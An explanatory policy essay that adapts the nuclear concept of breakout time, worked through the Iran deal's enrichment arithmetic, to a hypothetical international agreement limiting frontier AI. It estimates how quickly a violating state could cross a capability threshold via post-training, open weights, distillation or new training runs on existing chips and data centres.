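# Breakout time in AI arms control: how long a violator needs and what that time is worth

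## What breakout time means for uranium and for AI

Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to violate or leave an arms-control agreement and its possession of the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually describes how fast a country with a civilian uranium programme could produce the material for a bomb. If a violator can finish before the other parties can detect and stop the violation, the agreement depends entirely on trust. An agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) would have the same weakness. No such agreement is in force, so the concept is best learned from the nuclear case, where specialists have published their calculations.

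The best-known case is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The United States left it in 2018. When the talks began, Iran was weeks away from a bomb's worth of material. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), US negotiators had instructions to extend that to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Once Iran had carried out its first obligations, in January 2016, the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* gave the breakout time as "two to three months" before and "12 months or more" after.

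### How the Iran deal produced a year

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb normally takes uranium enriched to about 90%. Iran's centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together in cascades. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU). Breakout time is roughly the number of SWU needed to produce enough material for one bomb, divided by the number the centrifuges can together deliver in a year.

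That gives negotiators two things to limit. E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) limited Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years, and to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years. The centrifuge limit slows enrichment, and the stock limit reduces how much of the work is already done. Kemp's *Setting a Goal for Iran Talks* (2013), written as the negotiations were getting under way, called enriched uranium "stored" separative work.

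The inputs for a worked example come from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, and the formula from Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their concentrations of uranium-235. Suppose first that Iran had all the low-enriched uranium it could want. A finished core of 16 kg, with a fifth of the material lost in processing, takes 20 kg of product at 90%. The feed is at 3.5% and the waste at 1%. For the uranium-235 to balance, the plant must take in 712 kg of uranium (1,053 kg when it is in the form of gas) and discard 692 kg. The function V comes to 1.758 for the product, 4.503 for the waste and 3.085 for the feed, so the bill is:

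20 × 1.758 + 692 × 4.503 − 712 × 3.085 ≈ 955 SWU

The Wisconsin Project estimates from Iran's production records that an IR-1 centrifuge delivers about 0.79 SWU a year. The permitted 5,060 machines therefore deliver 3,997 SWU a year, or 333 a month. Starting with 1,053 kg of enriched uranium gas, they would produce enough material for a bomb in 2.9 months, a small improvement on the 1.6 months that the roughly 9,000 machines running in 2015 would have needed. The cap on the stock adds more time. With only 300 kg of gas, Iran would have to start mostly from natural uranium, which takes about 4,000 SWU per bomb, or twelve months with the permitted machines.

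The match survives two corrections only because they happen to cancel. The Wisconsin Project's twelve-month estimate leaves out the permitted 300 kg stock, which represents nearly 900 SWU of enrichment already done if the plant leaves 0.3% of uranium-235 in its waste. Including that stock shortens the estimate to a little over nine months. But 16 kg is a small amount by official standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts 25 kg of contained uranium-235 as the "significant quantity" for one weapon, and the Washington Institute estimates that producing this much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Subtracting the work already done on the stock from this larger total brings the estimate back to just over twelve months.

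A bigger disagreement was over centrifuges that were not running. Iran had put about 1,000 second-generation centrifuges, the IR-2m, into storage. At about 3.7 SWU a year each, they would nearly double the permitted capacity if reinstalled. US officials assumed Iran would leave them in storage during a breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) called reinstallation likely and estimated a breakout time of seven months instead of twelve. The disagreement was about what Iran would do, not about the physics. The institute's later *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* raised the estimate to eight months and noted that Iran did redeploy the IR-2m fairly quickly after 2018.

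The one-year breakout time was also temporary by design. From year 11 of the deal, Iran could begin replacing its old centrifuges with better ones, and the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Iran's enrichment capacity would roughly triple by the end of year 13. That would cut the breakout time from twelve months to about four.

All these figures measure only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* says the state would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the other components and fit the result to a missile, which takes "several months or longer". States also normally test their designs, and monitors would very likely detect an explosion. The association adds that Iran was very unlikely to abandon its treaty commitments for a single untested weapon, so measuring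 the time to one bomb also makes Iran look closer to a usable arsenal than it was. It is still reasonable to end the estimate at enrichment, because the later steps are easier to hide and outsiders can't count on seeing much of them.

The one-year figure was a design target that governments had set for themselves, and inspectors never certified it. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *A Historic Deal with Iran*, when reporters asked Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, whether his agency had confirmed the figure, he replied that his agency did not have the task of addressing the "concept" of breakout. His job was to detect diversion.

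### Open breakout, covert projects and the time to respond

The twelve-month estimate is for an open breakout, in which the violator uses its declared facilities and the other parties can see the violation almost at once. A covert project, which nuclear writers call a "sneak-out", uses undeclared facilities and is meant to stay hidden until it has succeeded. The Arms Control Association notes that US intelligence agencies judged a sneak-out the more likely route for Iran, so the most quoted number in the debate measured the less likely one.

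A covert project is slower. Defense One says that breakout time would be "much longer" if Iran used only secret sites, since it would have to do without the plants and material under inspection. But the other side may also learn of it much later, or never. The JCPOA therefore had the IAEA monitor the supply chain as well as the plants, covering uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20, so that a secret plant would need a secret source for nearly everything in it. Five months before the deal, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) had criticized Washington for not demanding inspections invasive enough to rule out a stock of undeclared centrifuges. Better centrifuges add to that concern because a hidden plant needs fewer of them, as *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser,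 Mian and colleagues, 2014) points out.

Whichever route the violator takes, the agreement protects the other parties only if:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Kemp argued in 2013 that even if inspectors detected a dash for the bomb instantly, a response would still take time, particularly a political one. He thought a short breakout time might be enough if the plan was to bomb the plant, but he expected bombing to work only for a while, after which Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build somewhere secret. He wanted a breakout time closer to a year, long enough to restore the harshest sanctions and for them to take effect before anyone resorted to force.

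In an invented example, breakout takes twelve months, and the other side needs two months to detect the violation, one to confirm it, three to decide what to do and four to do it. That adds up to ten months, leaving two to spare. Because the steps after detection take eight months, the response window, the period in which the other side can still learn of the violation and answer it effectively, closes at the end of month four. If breakout takes only seven months, even detection on the first day is too late. A covert project that takes two years still succeeds if the first evidence appears in month 17, because fewer than eight months remain.

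Neither a long breakout time nor better monitoring is reassuring by itself, as the last and middle cases show, respectively.

### What an AI agreement would have to count

An AI agreement would need limits that serve the same purpose as the caps on centrifuges and stockpiles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a detailed draft with specific numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), and they concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

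Chips are the nearest equivalent to centrifuges. Training and running a large AI model takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which companies do on specialised chips. This processing capacity is called compute, and analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Frontier development takes thousands of these chips and they are expensive, which makes it conceivable to count them. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Like centrifuges, chips have innocent and forbidden uses. The same hardware can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

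A training run repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data better. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. As with uranium, the breakout time for the run alone is a simple division, in this case the FLOP the run needs divided by the FLOP the violator's chips deliver in a day. The draft agreement would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers have already trained models with more than the proposed limit. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

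A training run produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips and modify it. Training is the expensive part, and the owner pays for it only once.

After the first training run, developers usually train a model further, which is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process reinforces the successful attempts. Post-training usually takes less compute than the original run. A violator who post-trains existing weights has a head start somewhat like the one Iran would get by feeding its centrifuges low-enriched uranium, which in the calculation above reduced the work needed from about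 4,000 SWU to 955. No formula gives the size of the equivalent reduction for AI.

### Where uranium is a poor guide

The cap on Iran's uranium stockpile was enforceable because uranium is a physical material. By the White House's account, Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad before the deal took effect, and after that it no longer had that material. Model weights are a file, so a state can delete the copy in a declared data centre and keep another on a drive elsewhere, and an inspector at the data centre would see nothing wrong. An agreement can require deletion, but showing that no copy survives is far harder than weighing cylinders of gas. However, a copy is of little use without hardware, and nobody can copy a chip over a network. Scher and colleagues build their verification around chips for much this reason, since chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work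 takes a lot of them. This safeguard is weaker when the violator's remaining work takes less compute, and if it takes little, the copied weights may be most of what the violator needs.

AI systems also speed up work on their successors. Uranium enrichment is only faintly similar. About three quarters of the separative work toward weapon grade is done by the time uranium reaches 3.5%, but the centrifuges don't run any faster as a result. An AI model that writes code and helps with experiments does raise the rate of progress, and Scher and colleagues noted in late 2025 that some large technology companies were already crediting AI with a substantial fraction of their code. If AI systems come to automate AI research altogether, they think a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The independent forecasts they cite put the median date for such automation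 between 2028 and 2033. This is conjecture, and chips would still limit how many experiments even very fast researchers could run. Even so, anyone who projects a violator's progress in a straight line, as the four-month estimate for Iran's year 13 did with centrifuge capacity, will overestimate the breakout time if the violator's best model can contribute substantially to research.

The endpoint of a breakout is also harder to define for AI than for uranium. The IAEA's 25 kg is a convention, and specialists dispute it. The Wisconsin Project uses 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium and cites experts who think a moderately skilled designer could manage with seven. These estimates differ by a factor of about four at most, and the underlying physics doesn't change. AI has no agreed threshold. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI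 capability levels", and they chose a low limit for that reason. A limit in FLOP also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP some years into an agreement might yield a considerably stronger model than the same run today, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell a little every year, by an amount nobody could predict. This uncertainty is one reason to want a bigger margin than Iran's single year, and at least one proposal for an AI pause asks for two to three years.

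### Ceiling, threshold and what the violator already holds

For either technology, breakout time is roughly the remaining work divided by the rate at which the violator can do it, plus setup time. Glaser and colleagues, for instance, allowed two weeks for Iran to reconnect its cascades. An analyst can look up or measure nearly every term for uranium, but an estimate for AI depends on three choices or facts and is meaningless unless it states them.

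Breakout time depends partly on the permitted ceiling, which is the most capable system or the largest training run that the agreement allows. A higher ceiling leaves a violator with less work to do and gives it a more capable AI system to help with that work.

Breakout time depends just as much on the dangerous threshold, the capability at which the clock stops. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, but they would halt progress earlier, before AI can automate AI research. By their account of the feedback loop, months or a few years could separate the two thresholds. If the parties to an agreement need most of a year to respond, that gap could determine whether the agreement works.

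What the violator already holds is the easiest of the three to overlook. The ceiling in the draft agreement is 10²⁴ FLOP, but DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of the two larger models named above, and anyone may have downloaded them. A violator would start from the best weights it has, regardless of the limit on new training. It would also have its own chips, staff and unpublished methods, so two parties to the same agreement could have different breakout times. An AI agreement would have to restrain the countries that lead the field, whereas the JCPOA had to restrain one country that had never built a bomb. The party with the shortest breakout time would be one whose existing weights are so close to the threshold that it could cross without another large training run.

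## Adapting a model that already exists

A violator whose model is already close to the dangerous threshold can post-train it, give it better tools, or use more computation on each answer. Developers publish what such work costs and how much it improves commercial skills such as mathematics and programming. But nobody has published a measurement of how long it takes to push a model across a dangerous threshold, so any breakout estimate for this route is an inference from ordinary engineering.

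### What post-training costs and adds

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case. The company started from V3, a model it had already trained, and used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored them by checking the final answer or by running the code against tests. The training process then calculated for each attempt:

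advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

It adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 of these steps, each with 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

That took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours. Producing R1 itself, which is more readable and more broadly useful, took the same chips about another 80 hours. Including the preparation of example data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the original training of V3 at 2.66 million chip-hours and $5.3 million. DeepSeek therefore added the reasoning ability in less than twelve days of machine time, for under 6% of the cost of the base model.

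The gains were much larger in mathematics than in software repair or factual recall. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and R1 scored 79.8%, against 39.2% for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, R1 scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for V3. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30.1%, against 24.9% for V3. The method needs a reliable way to score attempts, so a violator would probably make faster progress on capabilities that a computer can check than on those that need laboratory tests.

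Newer projects vary widely in size. *Thomson* (2026) continued training existing large models on B200s, a later Nvidia chip. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) spent about two thirds of its chip-hours on continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text) and only 763 on reinforcement learning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the cost of a small reinforcement-learning stage, including its failures. At the cheap end, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) spent about $1,700 training a model to research questions and write reports, and the model matched the average score of an earlier system that cost over $30,000.

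| Project | Chip-hours | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 147,000 | 12 days on 512 chips |
| *Thomson*, large version | 87,842 | 7 days, if on 512 chips |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 53,000 | 4 days, if on 512 chips |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning only | 2,472 | 3 days on 16 chips for the larger model's run |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 753 | 4 days on 8 chips |

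The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which is well above the eight A100s in the last row, since the A100 is an older and slower chip than the H100. A FLOP limit would not necessarily catch such work either. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its post-training used well under 10% of its chips' capacity, because the chips spend much of their time generating text and waiting for one another. The post-training took 4,000 chip-hours but only 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²² at which the draft would start requiring approval for training runs.

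A lack of staff may not be much of an obstacle to routine post-training. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten AI agents 1,000 chip-hours each to post-train an Nvidia model that hadn't gone through its finishing stages. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to Nvidia's finished version across 12 benchmarks, and the worst closed 32%. Agents that used more compute did no better. However, the agents were trying to match a level that Nvidia's engineers had already reached, which is easier than surpassing it.

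Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, is the closest example of a large gain on a strong model. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on data that was mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's score rose from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and from 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%. Composer 2 launched within about seven and a half weeks of K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026; by 20 March, Willison (2026) had quoted Moonshot's congratulations on the launch.

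Composer still took a lot of compute, however. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor employee, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the pretraining. For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into its own training. Epoch AI estimates that the base model, K2.5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is the other 15%, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than thirty times the draft agreement's limit on a new run. Only a developer with a great many chips could do that much post-training quickly.

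### Better tools and more computation per answer

A model acts through a harness, the software that gives it tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. Engineers can improve the harness without changing the weights. Cursor's report gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, another test of software repair, in Cursor's harness. Moonshot reports 73.0% for the same model in its own setup, which leaves Composer 2, at 73.7%, only 0.7 points ahead. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, scored 64.8% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, while OpenAI reports 77.3%, although Cursor counted as failures three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked. These differences are about as large as those from post-training, and they require programmers' time rather than a training run that an inspector might notice.

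A violator can improve any model's results immediately by using more computation when running it. When R1-Zero answered each AIME problem many times and gave its most frequent answer, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The violator has to run the extra attempts every time, and choosing the most frequent answer works only if the answers can be compared.

The gain from extra computation also looks smaller on recent models. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.4 scores 156.1, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, scores 157.7. That difference is well within the uncertainty of both estimates. Extra computation might get a violator past a threshold it has nearly reached, but probably not much further.

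### Getting a model to start from

The easiest way for a violator to get a model is to download openly released weights, which it can do years before it decides to break an agreement. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails, so the violator need not keep the developer's restrictions.

Theft would give the violator a closed frontier model, possibly one that its developer had never released. The obstacle is the developer's security, which can't be judged from training costs. The file itself is easy to move. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on an ordinary drive. Cursor routinely sent updated weights of that size between data centres in the United States and Europe through commercial cloud storage, transmitting only a few gigabytes of changes at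 a time. A thief would also lack the developer's harness and training problems, and would need engineers who could get an unfamiliar model running. But if the theft comes before the decision to violate, the time it takes doesn't count towards breakout.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The violator needs only access to the stronger model, not its weights. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with 800,000 examples, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the text needed at around 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from them.

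Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten, and that a follower would still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The leader can limit distillation by withholding its best model, but it can't take back outputs that others have already collected. Most importantly for breakout, distillation mainly helps a follower catch up. It can bring a weaker party close to the permitted ceiling, but that party would need another method to go beyond it.

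### The lowest starting point an agreement can enforce

Governments could order a company to delete its closed weights, but they could not recall an open model. People had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times from a single platform, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. An agreement therefore cannot force a violator to start from anything weaker than the best open model on the day it takes effect, and a ceiling below that level would bind only the parties that comply.

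How far open models trail the frontier depends on the measure used. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

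Tests of cyber capabilities give similar or somewhat longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. However, the newsletter Interconnects points out that standard tests use simple harnesses rather than the ones in which developers train their models. A violator would not limit itself to simple harnesses.

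So even an agreement that destroyed every closed frontier model would set a violator back by only about four to seven months of progress at the pace of 2026. Breakout could take longer than that, because the followers who closed earlier gaps had their own large computing clusters and a leader to copy, and a violator might have neither. The short lag also means that if an agreement stopped the leaders but let other developers catch up and publish their models, everyone could soon download a model at the ceiling.

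Existing models already exceed some possible thresholds. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If an agreement had set its danger threshold at that ability, the breakout time would be zero.

### Whether the route takes only days or weeks

The final training run takes days or weeks, but breakout time also includes the work before it. DeepSeek tried its method on a smaller model first. Cursor had already built two versions of Composer and a system for running hundreds of thousands of simulated computers. Failed attempts added 46% to the cost of reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2*. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, other developers took months to follow, as Epoch AI notes, even though they knew it was possible. A violator with the recipe,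 training problems and staff ready might finish in one to eight weeks. One that has to work out the recipe should expect to take months, unless it did that work while still complying with the agreement.

The formula for the advantage shows why the distance to the threshold matters so much. If the model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including at least one success, so training often has something to reinforce. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to 1.6%. In nearly every group, all 16 attempts then get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

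Researchers disagree about how firm this limit is. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects among a model's existing abilities and does not teach it new ones. If so, training should raise the average score but not the best-of-K score, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. Cursor found that both rose while it trained Composer 2, and concluded that the model had learned to solve problems it previously could not. The evidence is Cursor's own and covers only programming, but it fits the idea that practice on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) goes further and argues that training infrastructure, not model size, is the main bottleneck for programming agents. Its model ranked second to Claude Opus 4.8 on repairs to large software projects, but was only competitive on command-line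 and scientific programming.

There is better evidence that the base model matters. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned more beforehand ended up with higher rewards. DeepSeek's record also suggests that the early gains were unusually easy. On Epoch AI's scale, V3 scored 133 in December 2024 and the updated R1 scored 142 in May 2025. That jump took about 20% more compute and was larger than the gap between open and closed models. V3.2 reached 146 in December 2025, only about four points higher. A developer gets the gain from teaching a model to reason only once, and today's open models already have it.

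Cursor's plans are further evidence of this. After two rounds of training on Kimi K2.5, Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train a significantly larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute, and expects a major leap from it. Cursor is promoting its next product, and its plans don't prove that more training on K2.5 would have brought no further gains. But Cursor had already put most of Composer 2.5's compute into post-training, and it has decided that its next large gain needs a new base model.

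## Training a new frontier model on chips already in hand

A violator that can't cross the dangerous threshold by improving an existing model has to train a new one. If it already has the chips, a simple division gives the length of the main training run:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

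### How long the final run takes

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation, the same run would take:

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

With 500,000 chips it would take 29 days, provided that the larger cluster works as efficiently as the smaller one.

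The 40% utilisation is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 102 days on 100,000 chips, which implies a utilisation of about 56%. Both of its Grok 4 estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15–35% for the original training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 25%, the training run would take 231 days instead of 145.

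Reinforcement learning is slower still. Denain and Wu assume at most 20% utilisation for it, and their appendix uses a range of 1–10%. If a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, that fifth would take 116 days, as long as the other four fifths at 40%. A violator whose method relies on reinforcement learning could therefore need much longer than the same FLOP total would take at 40%.

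The leading developers already have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 that range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. In theory, SpaceXAI could have repeated the Grok 4 run in 24 days and OpenAI in eight. In practice, these chips are spread over many sites, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers. But one site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by June 2026, enough to repeat the run in 13 days if it did nothing else.

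A company would hesitate to use its chips this way. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, one very large run would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which an analyst it quotes called "pretty irresponsible". A government that had decided to break an agreement might do it anyway. It could also take chips from other owners, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. But customers would notice the missing capacity, so this method suits an open breakout.

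The same formula shows why a limit on unmonitored chips matters. A violator with only the 16 H100s that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, training a model at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, would need:

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ five years

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 730 days for this case. That figure requires the chips to run at almost exactly their peak 16-bit speed for two years. Lower-precision arithmetic would raise the peak and make 730 days less implausible, but the run would still be unusually long. By contrast, 100,000 H100s at a declared site would reach the limit on training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP, in seven hours. The limit therefore causes almost no delay once the operator of a large site decides to ignore it. Any delay has to come from the additional computation needed to get from the limit to the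 dangerous threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the final run. Developers first collect and prepare data, generate synthetic examples and try out ideas on smaller models. Some runs fail, and some finished models are not worth releasing. Post-training and testing come after the final run.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of this work lies outside the final run. For OpenAI, they used earlier estimates of its 2024 spending. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the research and development (R&D) compute spending reported in documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. They converted the FLOP of the companies' models into dollars with the formula above, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and compared the result with that spending from about a quarter earlier.

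| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs here include post-training. MiniMax's higher share depends partly on an uncertain estimate for one model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind those models. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably made up a higher share of FLOP.

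A violator that had to repeat all of this work on the same 100,000 chips would need about four years if the 145-day final run made up a tenth of the total. With 500,000 chips, it would need about 290 days. At MiniMax's share, it would need 21 months with 100,000 chips and four months with 500,000. These are rough upper bounds, because much of the spending went to basic research or to other models, and a violator could do many of its experiments before breaking the agreement, unless the agreement also restricted research.

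A follower should also need fewer experiments than a leader, since it can learn from publications, rumours and the leader's models. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI concludes from the same figures that learning from others hasn't spared these followers the cost of experimenting.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, an outsider watching only for record-breaking runs would have wrongly concluded that the company was slowing down. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in the final run but probably more in total, once experiments are included. OpenAI's R&D spending on compute was then on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

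Testing matters for breakout even if the violator doesn't care about safety. As MIRI points out, developers can't know what a model can do until they have trained it. A violator may finish its run, find that the model falls short of the threshold, and have to start again.

A developer with tested methods, prepared data and 500,000 chips might therefore need about a month for the main run. Finishing the model might take another one to eight weeks, at the pace of the post-training projects described earlier. This estimate is an engineering inference and assumes that the first attempt works. A year is more realistic than a month for a violator that still has to develop its methods, and the time would depend more on its researchers than on the formula.

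### Chips without a data centre

A violator might have the chips but nowhere to run them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country outside an agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the facilities. Citing Epoch AI, it reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, which draws as much power as about a million American homes, would take 12 months.

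The four months are well documented. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September, 131 days later. The first 25,000 chips were running after three and a half months. But SpaceXAI had a head start, because it converted a former Electrolux building and did not have to build the shell.

The 12-month figure was a projection, and Colossus 2 missed it. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, with xAI's plan for Colossus 2 at the short end. The later record in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows land clearing under way on 28 February 2025. By 6 April 2026, more than 13 months later, the computing equipment had about 490 MW, or about 640 MW in total with cooling and other overheads, which typically add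 around 30%. By 15 June the equipment had 946 MW, or about 1.2 gigawatts in total. The site therefore took between 13 and 15.5 months to pass a gigawatt.

These dates come mostly from satellite images and company filings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if the April estimate was too low by that factor, Colossus 2 was below a gigawatt that month.

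Other projects may be slower. A satellite analysis of American data centres due for completion in 2026 found that some major projects would probably miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware (*Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). The companies deny this. Shortages of labour, materials and grid power would also affect a government in a hurry, though it could override permits and take equipment from other projects.

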